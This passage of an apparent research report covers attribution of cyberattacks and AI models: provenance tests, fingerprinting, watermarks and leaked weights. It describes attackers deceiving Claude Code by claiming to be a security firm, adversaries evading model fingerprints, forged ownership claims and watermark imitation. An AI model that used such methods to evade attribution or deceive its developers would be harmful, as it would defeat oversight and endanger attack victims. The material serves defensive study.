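We can't estimate an error rate from these cases, because Baliga and colleagues chose them to illustrate errors. They do suggest that the quality of the evidence on the first day is a poor guide to its quality later. American officials suspected Iraq when they had little more to go on than the timing of the attacks and the gateway they came through, and three weeks later they had confessions.

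### After the culprit is named

Exposure often disrupts an operation, at least for a while. In February 2013, the security company Mandiant published a report on APT1, a group of hackers that it linked to a unit of the Chinese army. The activity described in the report stopped for 41 days, then stayed below its normal level until almost 160 days after publication, according to Mandiant figures that Rid and Buchanan cite. The hackers behind another operation, Careto, shut it down within an hour of Kaspersky's report in 2014. But after Kaspersky exposed a campaign called NetTraveler, the hackers moved their servers to Hong Kong and continued.

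It isn't clear that intruders shut down their operations because they were named. Two operations that Kaspersky exposed in 2013, MiniDuke and Icefog, shut down even though Kaspersky had not suggested a culprit or even a country. Once a report lists an operation's servers and programs, other potential victims can block them, so the intruders have to replace them even if nobody has identified who is responsible. A group that seems to have stopped may also have only moved to servers and programs that nobody has found yet.

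A longer study by FireEye, *Red Line Drawn* (2016), tracked intrusions by 72 suspected Chinese groups. It found a marked decline from the middle of 2014, soon after the indictment of the five Chinese officers and more than a year before the American and Chinese presidents agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets. The timing fits with public accusations having some effect, but FireEye also pointed to reforms within the Chinese military. The study can't separate these causes because it covers one country and has no comparison group. It also counted only the intrusions that FireEye could see.

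Indictments of foreign officers rarely lead to trials, because the accused are at home and their governments won't hand them over. Sanctions and expulsions are harsher, but their results are no clearer. In December 2016, the Obama administration expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions on Russia's intelligence agencies for interfering in the presidential election. A little over a year later, one of those agencies, Russian military intelligence, carried out a cyberattack on the Olympics.

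The agency did try harder to pass as someone else. Rid and Buchanan note that an intruder's efforts to cover its tracks can reveal a fear of reprisal. If fear was the motive here, punishment may have made the Russians more careful to disguise their attacks but no less aggressive. The disguise could also have had another purpose, such as embarrassing North Korea while its athletes competed in South Korea.

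Rid and Buchanan also warned in 2014 that if governments keep naming culprits who then face few consequences, states and criminals may stop fearing getting caught.

### A technical problem or a political one?

Some writers conclude that the technical side of attribution is largely solved. Repussard, in *There Is No Attribution Problem, Only a Diplomatic One*, argues that governments can now attribute attacks with high confidence by combining technical evidence, diplomatic knowledge and intelligence, and that the remaining question is how to respond. Rid and Buchanan come close to this view when they write that "attribution is what states make of it", meaning that the result depends on how much time, money and political capital a government invests.

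Naming a country is a political decision partly because it gives away secrets. In October 2012, the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described the attack on Saudi Aramco in a speech and, a few paragraphs later, mentioned Iran's ambitions in cyberspace. Journalists understood this as an accusation, but Panetta presented no evidence. The indictment of the Chinese officers 20 months later named the people, the victims and the stolen files, but it contained less technical detail than Mandiant had published about the same unit. Rid and Buchanan think governments should usually release more detail, because outsiders then find the accusation more credible and can add their own evidence, as several companies did with Stuxnet.

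Sakellariadis, in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'*, replies that knowing who carried out an attack isn't enough to deter the next one. A government that wants to punish the culprit must establish more than their identity, and the extra time and knowledge this takes discourage governments from relying on punishment at all. After the email theft, for example, CrowdStrike quickly named Russia, but the American government took almost four months to do so publicly and two years to charge individual officers.

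Repussard's view fits a rich country dealing with ordinary espionage that can afford to wait. It fits less well when the attribution has to be persuasive to others or fast. Rid and Buchanan argue that only states have enough sources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty, and some of those sources are too sensitive to share. A small country asked to join sanctions over a dangerous AI model might have to accept an American or Chinese agency's attribution without seeing the evidence. A government thinking of sabotaging a project before it finishes may not have the two weeks that American officials needed after the Olympics, let alone four months.

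### Attackers who use AI

AI companies have recently become a source of evidence, because a hacker who uses a company's model sends every request to that company's computers. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and spent the next ten days investigating. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations worldwide and succeeded in a few cases. The hackers had told the model that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences.

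Records like these are unusually detailed. The victim of a break-in sees only what the intruder did on its own network, whereas the AI company can see the intruder's instructions, working hours, account and payment details, and all the targets, including those where the attack failed. These records identify an account, but linking that account to a government still requires the kind of judgement that Rid and Buchanan describe. Anthropic published little of its evidence for that link, so outsiders had to trust the company, much as they had to trust Panetta.

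Attackers can also stay out of the company's records altogether. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued in November 2026. The agency said that since September it had seen many more attacks by people using "agentic offensive frameworks". This software was originally built for testing defences, and it lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. The attackers combined it with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

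Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips sends nothing to its developer, so the developer has no log to search. When access is resold, the developer's log shows only the reseller's account, which may mix requests from many customers. Company records may therefore provide their best evidence about attackers who were careless or who needed a leading model badly enough to risk being identified.

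Widely used hacking software doesn't identify the attacker either. The NCSC identified one framework, Artex, as the most prominent and named five others. According to Martin, Artex was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Hackers who write their own tools leave more clues to their identity in the code.

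The NCSC also found that these attacks are noisy and easy to detect, at least for now. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, better detection can still weaken deterrence if the newly detected attacks all look alike. It is unknown whether these attacks look alike, because the NCSC's warning covered how to keep attackers out, not who they were. Keeping attackers out is the right priority for most organisations, since the agency says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

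### What carries over to AI projects

Stealing a model's weights or sabotaging a training run is a computer intrusion, so the methods for attributing cyberattacks apply directly, with the same limits. The victim has logs and a strong motive to investigate. If Lindsay is right, the theft of a leading model's weights would probably lead the laboratory's government to assign its best investigators.

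The release of a dangerous model resembles these cyberattacks less closely. The water-plant model would have victims once attackers used it, and the damage would draw investigators. But they would first find the attackers, who may know only the fine-tuner's account name. Investigators would also have less repeated activity to study. They came to know groups such as APT1 because these groups attacked many targets over several years with the same equipment and methods, while a fine-tuner who uploads one model and then stops gives them a single sample.

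A secret training run has no victim while it is under way. It involves no break-in, so no company finds a strange file on its network or calls the police. The developer has the only complete logs and no reason to share them. Lindsay's argument is much weaker in this case, because the size of the danger attracts investigators only if someone already suspects that the project exists.

Governments looking for a secret training run would have to search without an incident to start from. Some sources that helped in Moonlight Maze, such as intercepted messages, informants and overhead pictures, could still be useful. But the officers who studied those pictures already knew which buildings to look at from earlier evidence. In a search for a secret training run, most of the work would be choosing the buildings.

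## Laboratory tests that trace a model or its output to its origin

Once somebody releases a model, the model itself is evidence. A provenance test compares a suspect model with a possible source to determine whether the suspect derives from it. The test can miss a real derivative or falsely match two unrelated models. Most researchers who design such tests want to help developers catch companies that use their models without permission, but a government could use the same tests to find out where the water-plant model came from.

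### Weights, answers or text

A test's usefulness depends on what the investigators have. If they have the suspect's weights, they can compare them directly with another model's. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), such methods distinguish unrelated models well as long as both sets of weights have the same layout, so that each number in one corresponds to a number in the other.

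If the suspect model runs on somebody else's computers, investigators can only send it questions and examine its responses. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating how probable each possible next token is. Some services reveal these probabilities, which are more informative than the answers alone. In the hardest case, investigators can't question the model and have only some text that it may have written.

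The water-plant model is an easy case in this respect because the fine-tuner uploaded the weights. If the fine-tuner had sold access through a website instead, investigators could only have sent the model prompts and studied its outputs. If they had first learned of the case from an engineer at a damaged water plant, they might have had only the attack code.

### Traces of the training order

Developers usually train a language model on documents in random order, and the model memorizes the later ones slightly better. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) turn this into a provenance test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. If the Canadian firm kept a record of its training order, it could measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each document in a sample. A derivative of the firm's model will tend to assign higher probabilities to the later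 documents. An unrelated model won't, even if its developer used the same documents, because that developer shuffled them differently.

The test produces a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong if the suspect had nothing to do with the firm's training run. For n documents and a rank correlation of ρ between their probability and their place in the order, the test calculates

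t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

and then works out how often chance alone would produce a value of t that large. The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many documents. With a correlation of 0.02 and 1,000 documents, t is about 0.6, and chance would produce such a result 26% of the time. With 100,000 documents, t is about 6.3, and the p-value is roughly one in eight billion.

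The random shuffle makes this p-value exact. Other tests have to use a sample of models to estimate how much unrelated models usually resemble each other, and the sample may not be representative of the next case.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on just over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with published training data. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In the three weakest results, fine-tuning had made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed a probable labelling mistake. The documentation for one Pythia model says it was trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ suggests that its developers used the original dataset.

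The main limitation is that the tester needs the training data in the order the model saw it, which developers may be reluctant to disclose for commercial or copyright reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. An outsider would also want proof that the recorded order is older than the suspect model, since a dishonest accuser could otherwise invent an order that fits.

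A developer whose secret weights had been stolen would have a strong reason to run this test, but the Canadian firm might be reluctant to, because a match could make it liable for the damage.

### Answers that only relatives share

A test can also look for fingerprints in a model's answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, a method that uses prompt injection, which is text that overrides a model's normal behaviour. LLMPrint prompts a base model to output a random word and adds text that makes it slightly prefer one particular word to another. It repeats this for about 300 pairs of words. Models derived from the base model tend to keep these preferences, while unrelated models share them only by coincidence. The method sets the threshold for a match by first measuring how much models known to be unrelated agree.

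Hu and colleagues tested five base models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, against 463 fine-tuned models and 230 compressed ones. When they could see the suspect models' output probabilities, they recognised 90–97% of the fine-tuned derivatives, depending on the base model, and 88–96% of the compressed ones. When they could see only the answers, they recognised 87–96% of the fine-tuned derivatives and 81–98% of the compressed ones. They falsely matched at most 1.5% of unrelated models.

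Most of the derivatives that the method missed had deteriorated badly. The missed versions of one Mistral model, for example, scored about 20% lower than the original on standard tests of general ability. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the fingerprints are sound, and they probably are against a company that wants to steal a good general-purpose model. The result is less reassuring in the water-plant case, because someone who wants a model for one kind of attack can accept losing much of its general ability.

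*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model derives from a source model by comparing their wrong answers, much as a teacher detects copying. Two students who give the same right answers may both have studied, but the same unusual wrong answers suggest copying. The test starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public test of knowledge. It keeps 40 that the source model gets wrong in a consistent way, whatever the order of the options, and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. It then measures how much of the source's pattern of answers the suspect has inherited.

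In one illustration, the model Qwen-2.5-7B and its chat version gave the same answer to 39 of the 40 selected questions, while an unrelated Qwen3 model agreed with Qwen-2.5-7B on only 10. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the figures were 32 and 21, so the selected questions distinguished the related model from the unrelated one much more clearly.

The full experiment covered 56 public models in 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. At a threshold that falsely matched 1% of unrelated pairs, the test correctly identified 86 of the related pairs (87.8%) and produced about seven false matches. On a second set of 1,260 pairs, in which some models ran with different instructions or settings, it identified 93.5% of the related pairs.

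Zhang and colleagues also ran LLMPrint on their 770 pairs, and it detected only 7.1% of the related pairs at the same false-match rate. In its inventors' own tests on one Llama model, it had detected 94% of the fine-tuned derivatives from their answers alone. Part of the difference arose because many of the source models had received the questions as plain text, while the suspect models received the same questions laid out as a chat. When Zhang and colleagues used plain text throughout, the best rival method's detection rate rose from 19% to 82%.

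A published error rate therefore applies to the models tested and the way they were questioned. The water-plant model might not resemble the models either team tested, which were mostly ones nobody had altered to avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume no such alteration, and they advise against using their scores as the sole basis for attribution or punishment.

A fine-tuner determined to evade detection could do so more often than the ordinary ones in these experiments. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that most of the many kinds of fingerprint it examined had a weakness that an adversary could exploit almost every time. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, adversaries who knew the exact prompts could escape detection, but those who knew only the general method almost never did. This leaves a government with a dilemma, because keeping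 the prompts secret makes a test harder to evade but also harder for outsiders to check.

### One suspect and 455 candidates

A company that thinks a competitor has copied its model needs to make only one comparison, but investigators with an unlabelled file may have to make hundreds, each of which could produce a false match. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, collected 455 models from Hugging Face. Comparing the water-plant model with all of them, using a test that gives a false match 1% of the time, would produce four to five false matches on average (455 × 0.01) if none is an ancestor. If one is an ancestor and the test has an 88% chance of recognising it, a match picked at random has only about a one-in-six chance of being the right one.

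Keeping the chance of even one false match at about 1% across 455 comparisons would require a false-match rate of about 0.00002 (0.01/455) per comparison. A stricter threshold also makes the test more likely to miss the real ancestor. Comparing the suspect only with the 78 original models among the 455 would reduce the problem, but could never reveal that the fine-tuner had started from somebody else's derivative.

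It is also hard to prove that a test has such a low error rate. If a test gives no false matches in N independent comparisons of unrelated models, its false-match rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. With the 672 unrelated pairs in the Stemma experiment, even a perfect score would have ruled out only rates above 0.45%. Demonstrating a rate of 0.00002 would take about 150,000 comparisons without a false match.

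The training-order test avoids this problem because its p-value comes from the random shuffle. A p-value of one in a hundred million would remain convincing after 455 comparisons. Even after two million comparisons, roughly one for each public model on Hugging Face in 2025, the chance of a false match that strong would be 2%. But few developers have published their training order, so investigators couldn't make most of those comparisons.

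Qiu and colleagues deal with the problem by testing the candidates together. They have the suspect and every candidate continue 100,000 unfinished sentences, and measure how much each candidate's completions differ from the suspect's. If the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, they move it to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the rest. They stop when the closest remaining candidate is no closer than chance would explain. The list can therefore contain several ancestors, such as a base model and an intermediate fine-tune, or none.

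When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 candidates. Methods that compared the suspect with one candidate at a time became less accurate as the number of candidates grew, particularly when none was an ancestor.

All 455 models had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. When a suspect model had one ancestor or none, a larger pool of candidates made the results somewhat worse, because it was more likely to contain a close relative that could be mistaken for the ancestor. The mathematical guarantee also covers only ancestors in the pool. If the fine-tuner started from a model that investigators had never seen, a correct test would return an empty list, or perhaps name a related model that the fine-tuner had not used.

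### An American model with Chinese ancestors

Even a correct match can mislead about which country a model comes from. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by the companies Cisco and VAIL, examined the Nemotron models of the American chipmaker NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's documentation, it built some on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on its own weights.

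Cisco's test compares weights and covered 184 models, while VAIL's compares behaviour and covered 1,159. For each Nemotron model, both companies listed the most similar models (15 in Cisco's test and 100 in VAIL's) and counted how many were Qwen models. The table compares the average across Nemotron models with Qwen's share of all the models in each collection.

| Origin of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of similar models, by weights | Qwen share of similar models, by behaviour |
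|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole collection | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both tests ranked the three groups in the order the documentation would suggest, so NVIDIA's further training had not erased the traces of the models' origin. The results for NVIDIA's own weights are harder to interpret. These weights are not particularly similar to Qwen's, but the models' behaviour is. Chang and colleagues suggest that the similarity may come from training on text written by Qwen models, which NVIDIA is known to have used in some of its work, but they can't rule out that differences between the two collections explain it.

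Individual models also varied widely around the averages. In VAIL's test, the Qwen share for models built on Qwen ranged from 0% to 54%, so at least one of them had no Qwen model among its 100 closest. The method can show that a group of models has Qwen ancestors, but it could easily be wrong about a single suspected model.

If someone fine-tuned one of these Nemotron models to attack water plants, a government could truthfully call it a derivative of an American model or of a Chinese one. Neither description would identify the fine-tuner's country, and officials might be tempted to choose whichever suited them.

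### Naming a model from its output

Victims of an attack may have only the text or code that a model produced. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) gave 799 prompts to 19 models from eight families, including Llama, Qwen, Claude and Gemini. They trained a simple program to identify which model wrote each answer from its layout, grammar, vocabulary and meaning.

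| Task | Correct | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among eight models from different families | 81% | 12.5% |
| The same, after another model has reworded the answers and a program has removed the formatting | 56% | 12.5% |
| The same, with only the first 50 words of the reworded answers | about 22% | 12.5% |
| Choose among the eight when the prompt was to rewrite a given text | 36% | 12.5% |
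| Choose between two Llama models | 61–72% | 50% |
| Choose between a model and a smaller one distilled from it (trained to imitate it) | 75–99.6% | 50% |

The program does well with long, open-ended answers from very different models. It does worse when the prompt leaves the model little choice about what to write, as much attack code probably does too. It was close to guessing when it had to tell apart versions of one Llama model that differed only slightly in how strongly fine-tuning had affected them. This is a problem for attribution because two fine-tuners who start from the same base model may produce models about as similar as those versions.

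The program also had to choose from a fixed list of eight models, so it would have named one of them even if a ninth had written the text. An investigator could easily mistake that answer for an identification.

### Can text ever identify a model for certain?

*Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) approaches the question mathematically, treating a model as the set of all texts it can produce. An investigator sees more and more of these texts, and succeeds if they eventually settle on the right model and never change their answer afterwards. In 1967, the mathematician E. Mark Gold introduced this approach to study how a learner might identify a language.

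If the number of possible models is unlimited, the investigator may never identify the right one. Any finite collection of texts from a general-purpose model could also have come from another model fine-tuned to produce just those texts. If the number of models is limited and each can write different things, the investigator will eventually see texts that rule out every wrong one. But large language models can produce almost any text with the right prompt, and they differ mainly in how often they produce it. Cebrian and colleagues prove that even two models that differ in this way can be impossible to tell apart.

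The proof uses two imaginary models that write only rows of the letter x. Both can write a row of any length, but with different probabilities. The first writes a single x with probability 3/8 and a double x with probability 3/8, while for the second these probabilities are 5/8 and 1/8. The probabilities also differ for longer rows. If an investigator sees one row of each length, starting with the shortest, the list is the same for both models, so it doesn't show which model wrote it.

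This result is weaker than it sounds because the proof works only when an adversary has arranged the sample to hide how often each model produces each kind of output, which Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge. Over all lengths, the first model writes a row with an odd number of letters half of the time, and the second five-sixths of the time. In 100 ordinary outputs, the investigator would expect about 50 odd rows from the first model and 83 from the second, and could tell them apart with great confidence.

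The assumption has some basis, because attackers do choose which outputs to use. Someone who sends a single carefully selected email may reveal almost nothing about the model. But someone who runs thousands of automated accounts can hardly select every message, so their messages will show what the model tends to write. Investigators might still have a method that usually works, even though the proof rules out one that always does.

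Cebrian and colleagues also estimate how fast the list of candidate models is growing. If C is the number of closed models, O the number of open ones and D the number of public datasets, and if each open model is fine-tuned on at most one dataset, the number of possible models is

N = C + O(1 + D)

They had records of 359 models and 112 datasets up to January 2025. If 270 of the models were open, for example, N would be 89 + 270 × 113, or 30,599. They estimate that N is just over 30,000 and doubles every six months. If fine-tuners can combine up to three datasets, N is close to ten million and doubles in less than four months.

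These formulas count the models that people could make from known ingredients, and most of those combinations may not exist. But fine-tuners also use private data, and Hugging Face's two million public models already far exceed the lower estimate.

A later version of this work, *The LLM Attribution Crisis* (2025), estimates that tracing one year of American AI output would take 200 years on a supercomputer, but investigators of an attack don't need to trace all of it. In the earlier version, Cebrian and colleagues estimate that checking a single text of 100,000 tokens against every known model would take minutes on the fastest supercomputer. A more serious obstacle is that investigators can't run closed models and would need each developer's help.

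### The training-order test on text alone

Investigators can sometimes ask a narrower question instead of choosing from a huge list of candidate models. In a test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, a developer checks whether a text comes from its own model or any derivative of that model, which groups thousands of candidates together. The test looks for traces of one particular training run, which another model with the same abilities wouldn't have.

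The first method looks for short phrases that a text shares with the model's training data, and checks whether more of them come from late in training. It needs a lot of text. For one Pythia model, 640,000 tokens gave a typical p-value of 0.3, which is no evidence. With 1.28 million tokens the p-value was 0.025, and with 19.2 million it was 0.00026. The method might be useful for estimating how much of a social network's content comes from a certain model, but not for tracing a few emails.

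For the second method, the developer repeats the last part of the training several times with the data in a different order. If the text fits the original model better than it fits these near-copies, the original or one of its derivatives probably wrote it. In experiments with very small models, 320 tokens of text were enough for a p-value below 0.001. For an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, 640 tokens gave a typical p-value of 0.0014, but the p-value was above 0.06 in a quarter of the trials.

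This result shows that about a page of text can sometimes be enough to tell apart models with overlapping abilities in practice. But retraining even a small part of a leading model is expensive, and only the developer can do it. Fine-tuning also weakens the traces. In the small models, the test stopped working once someone had fine-tuned the original on a number of documents equal to 1% of its training data. Fine-tuning could therefore hide the water-plant model's origin from someone who had only its attack code, even though a test of the uploaded file would reveal it.

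### Forged evidence of origin

An accuser may also be dishonest. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined schemes in which a developer registers a set of test inputs together with its own model's answers. If a suspect model later gives the same answers, a judge concludes that it is a copy. The paper showed that a malicious accuser could prepare inputs on which independently built models would also give the registered answers. The researchers surveyed 16 schemes and tested several of the best known, and false claims succeeded against all of those tested. One of the models wrongly identified as copies was the one behind Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition.

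A judge can require accusers to register their evidence, with a reliable date, before the suspect model exists. This prevents them from tailoring it to a particular suspect, but Liu and colleagues constructed false claims that succeeded even under this rule. A judge can also demand closer agreement between the models, though this makes real copies harder to detect.

The experiments used models that classify images, so they don't show how often the same trick would work on language models. *FIT-Print* (2025) also found existing fingerprints vulnerable to false claims, and proposes a kind meant to resist them. *SELF* (2025) takes its fingerprint from a model's weights instead of its answers to questions. A judge who has to rely on answers could at least try the accuser's inputs on several models known to be unrelated. If those models also match, the test is no evidence of where the accused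 model came from.

The dishonest accusers in these studies want to claim somebody else's model as their own. A fine-tuner who wants to frame a rival instead needs a dangerous model or text that seems to come from the rival. One way to produce such text is to train a model to imitate the rival's watermark, which *DITTO* (2025) shows can make a detector attribute the text to the wrong developer.

Fingerprints have a similar weakness. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, consider companies that charge customers for a strong model and secretly run a cheaper one. They found that a weak model could pass for a stronger one in tests with a limited number of questions. They also proved that a weak model with only light fine-tuning can't imitate the stronger one on every possible question, so a more varied test would help.

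In the model of Baliga and colleagues, a forger prefers to imitate suspects who are easy to identify. A well-known fingerprint or watermark might therefore make its owner a more attractive target. Nobody needs to forge anything to implicate the developer of an open-weight model, because a real derivative will pass every test. A developer that keeps its weights private has a better defence, since it could let a trusted inspector compare them with the suspect model's. An imitation that gives the right answers would probably still have very different weights.

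### From a model's ancestor to a person

A reliable match would trace the water-plant model's weights to the Canadian firm's model. But anyone could download that model, so the match would be almost no help in identifying who fine-tuned or uploaded the new one. Chang and colleagues similarly distinguish between the ancestry of a model's weights, the organisation that published it and whoever controls the computers it runs on. Establishing each of these requires different evidence.

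A match is more useful when few people had access to the ancestor, especially if its developer gave each person a differently marked copy. Suppose the test also finds a second, closer ancestor of the water-plant model, a fine-tune that only 40 accounts had downloaded. The host's download records would give investigators 40 names. Some of those names might be false, and a copy might have changed hands outside the site. Investigators would need payment records, chip-rental records or an informant to find out which of the 40, if any, made the water-plant model.

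## Leaked model weights and how their sources were traced

When private weights leak, investigators also start by listing the people who had a copy. Three such leaks became well known between 2022 and 2024, and only one of the developers said publicly where its leak came from.

### Three models that got out

The source code and weights of NovelAI's image generator leaked in October 2022. NovelAI is a subscription service for AI-written stories and anime-style pictures. The files spread through file-sharing networks, and the company said somebody had broken into its code repositories. An outside hacker was suspected, but nobody has publicly identified the intruder.

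NovelAI instead tried to have the copies taken down. The Hugging Face user ryuuusyutumodelleaked pointed to a copyright complaint that the company behind NovelAI had sent to Google on 12 November (*商用利用不可能 no commercial use*). GitHub (2022) published a takedown notice from NovelAI later that month, and noted that it had first given the owners of some or all of the affected repositories a chance to make changes. A company needs only the address of a copy to send such a notice, so the person who receives it may have had nothing to do with the break-in.

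Meta's language model LLaMA leaked through people who had authorized access. Meta released it in February 2023 to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. About a week later, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent, a link for downloading files from other users' computers, on the anonymous message board 4chan. The torrent included the versions with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023). A second torrent offered a different set of weights, so more than one person may have been involved.

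Anyone Meta had approved for access could have leaked the weights, and anyone in the AI community could apply. Boughedda, writing for Investing.com, reported that a Meta spokesperson did not deny the leak and repeated that the company's goal was to share models with researchers. Nobody has publicly identified llamanon, and there is no public record of a penalty. Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights* recounts that Meta released the next version, LLaMA 2, openly a few months later. That release left Meta with less reason to keep looking for the leaker.

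The first people to run a leaked model or explain it to others attract attention and could easily be blamed for the leak, but they may not have leaked the model or even used the leaked copy. The Verge asked the programmer Shawn Presser, who posts as shawwn, to confirm that he had downloaded LLaMA from 4chan. He replied that he had got it from Facebook, according to *A transcript of an interview I did for The Verge*.

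In January 2024, a model called miqu-1-70b appeared online, and an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in most early tests it did at least as well as the best open model from the French company Mistral. People soon suspected that it came from Mistral but disagreed about who had posted it. Some blamed an employee or a customer, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Mistral AI’s GPT-4 Competitor ‘Miqu-1-70b’ Leaked*. Others thought Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company was known for releasing models without announcement, as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* explains.

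Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, settled the question within days by saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised (compressed by storing each weight less precisely) and contained a watermark. Mensch did not name the employee or the customer, and he announced no penalty.

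### Marking each recipient's copy

A language model has billions of weights, and tiny changes to some of them make no noticeable difference to its answers. A developer can therefore put a different pattern of changes into each copy and record who received which pattern. If a copy leaks, the developer reads the pattern and looks up the recipient.

Mensch did not say that this was how Mistral found the customer. The watermark may have shown only that the model was Mistral's, and the company could have identified the employee from a login record or a confession. But a mark that differed between customers would explain how Mistral knew so quickly which customer to ask. The search was also narrow because Mistral had made the model for what Mensch called "a few selected customers".

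Meta had a much harder task tracing the LLaMA leak. It is not known to have marked the copies individually, and without marks, a leaked file looks the same whoever it came from. Meta could have compiled a list of approved users from its download records, but many of them worked in university laboratories where colleagues could open the same files.

Suppose the Canadian firm in the invented case had lent its model to 1,000 testers instead of publishing it, and a copy then appeared on a public site. If all the copies were identical, a perfect match would show only that the file was the firm's model. Even if the firm could rule out its own staff and hackers, it would have 1,000 equally likely suspects. If each copy had its own mark, the match would point to a single tester, say tester 417.

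But the mark only identifies which copy leaked, and the firm wants to know who leaked it. Suppose tester 417 is a company where 20 people can open the file, and that 70 of every 100 such leaks come from someone with permission to open the file and the other 30 from an intruder. Each of the 20 employees then has a 3.5% chance (0.7/20) of being the leaker, which is far too low to justify punishing any of them. An intruder who leaks a stolen copy also frames its owner without forging anything. Since the Canadian firm knows every mark, one of its own employees could also have leaked a copy with tester 417's mark on it.

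The firm can still act on the match by refusing to lend tester 417 another model, because that tester failed to protect its copy, whoever leaked it. Testers who know this in advance have a reason to limit who can open the file and to record each time somebody does, and those records might identify the person who leaked it.

Two dishonest testers could defeat a badly designed mark by comparing their copies. Ten yes-or-no choices are enough to give 1,000 testers different marks, since they allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Two such marks typically differ in about five places, which the two testers can find and mix as they like. They can then make 32 possible marks, two of which are their own. About 29 of the other 30 belong to other testers, so a mixed copy would almost certainly incriminate someone innocent.

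A longer mark solves this problem. If each mark has 100 random places and the two testers mix their marks at random, the leaked copy will match each of their marks in about 75 places, but an innocent tester's in only about 50. The chance that any of the 998 innocent testers reaches 75 is about 0.03%. The firm could catch both culprits if the mark survives whatever else they do to the weights. Compressing the weights, for example, rounds them, which can erase small changes. Miqu's watermark survived compression, unless Mistral added it after compressing the model.

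### Thefts and claims of theft in 2026

More recent cases involve intruders who want money. In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of Mistral's source code and training data and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral traced the breach to a contaminated software development kit, a package of tools for programmers, and said that its core systems were unaffected. There is no report that the group took any weights. TeamPCP was easy to blame because a group selling stolen data has to tell buyers that it has the data. But the name is a pseudonym and doesn't reveal who the members are.

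Intruders reached model weights at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and fine-tunes models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials. It first announced that it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). On 24 October, an intruder got into its development machines through an outside cloud provider. On 9 November, Fireworks disclosed that a small number of customers had lost access keys, parts of datasets and the weights of unfinished models (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*).

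The security company Palo Alto Networks investigated the break-in that Fireworks discovered on 6 October and attributed it to a well-known criminal group with financial motives. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Fireworks believes the attackers were in the business of stealing the keys to companies' AI accounts and selling access to other people. The company whose keys are stolen pays the bill, which for some victims has exceeded $100,000 in a day. If the group wanted access to resell, the unfinished models may not have been its main target.

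Fireworks did not say who was responsible for the intrusion of 24 October, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The intruders may not have been the group behind the earlier hack, because stolen keys change hands, and Google's investigators found that some groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to others. Fireworks reported no arrests, and no penalty is publicly known.

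Sometimes it isn't clear whether anything has leaked. In November 2026, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, claimed on a page titled *numbat* to be publishing an unfinished Anthropic model with about 14 trillion parameters, and told readers not to ask about the source. As evidence, burner22 said that the name "numbat" had appeared in leaked Anthropic code in March, that the model's design was what one would expect, and that the numbers in the files were consistent with one another.

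A hoaxer could have arranged all of this. The name had been public for months, anyone can guess at a design, and random numbers packed in the right format would also be consistent. A complete set of files that produced good text when run would be better evidence, but it would show only that the model was real, not that it was Anthropic's. The company could compare the files with its own, but outsiders would have to trust its account of the result. A government that punished a suspected thief because of such a page might be responding to a theft that never happened.

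### Access without the weights

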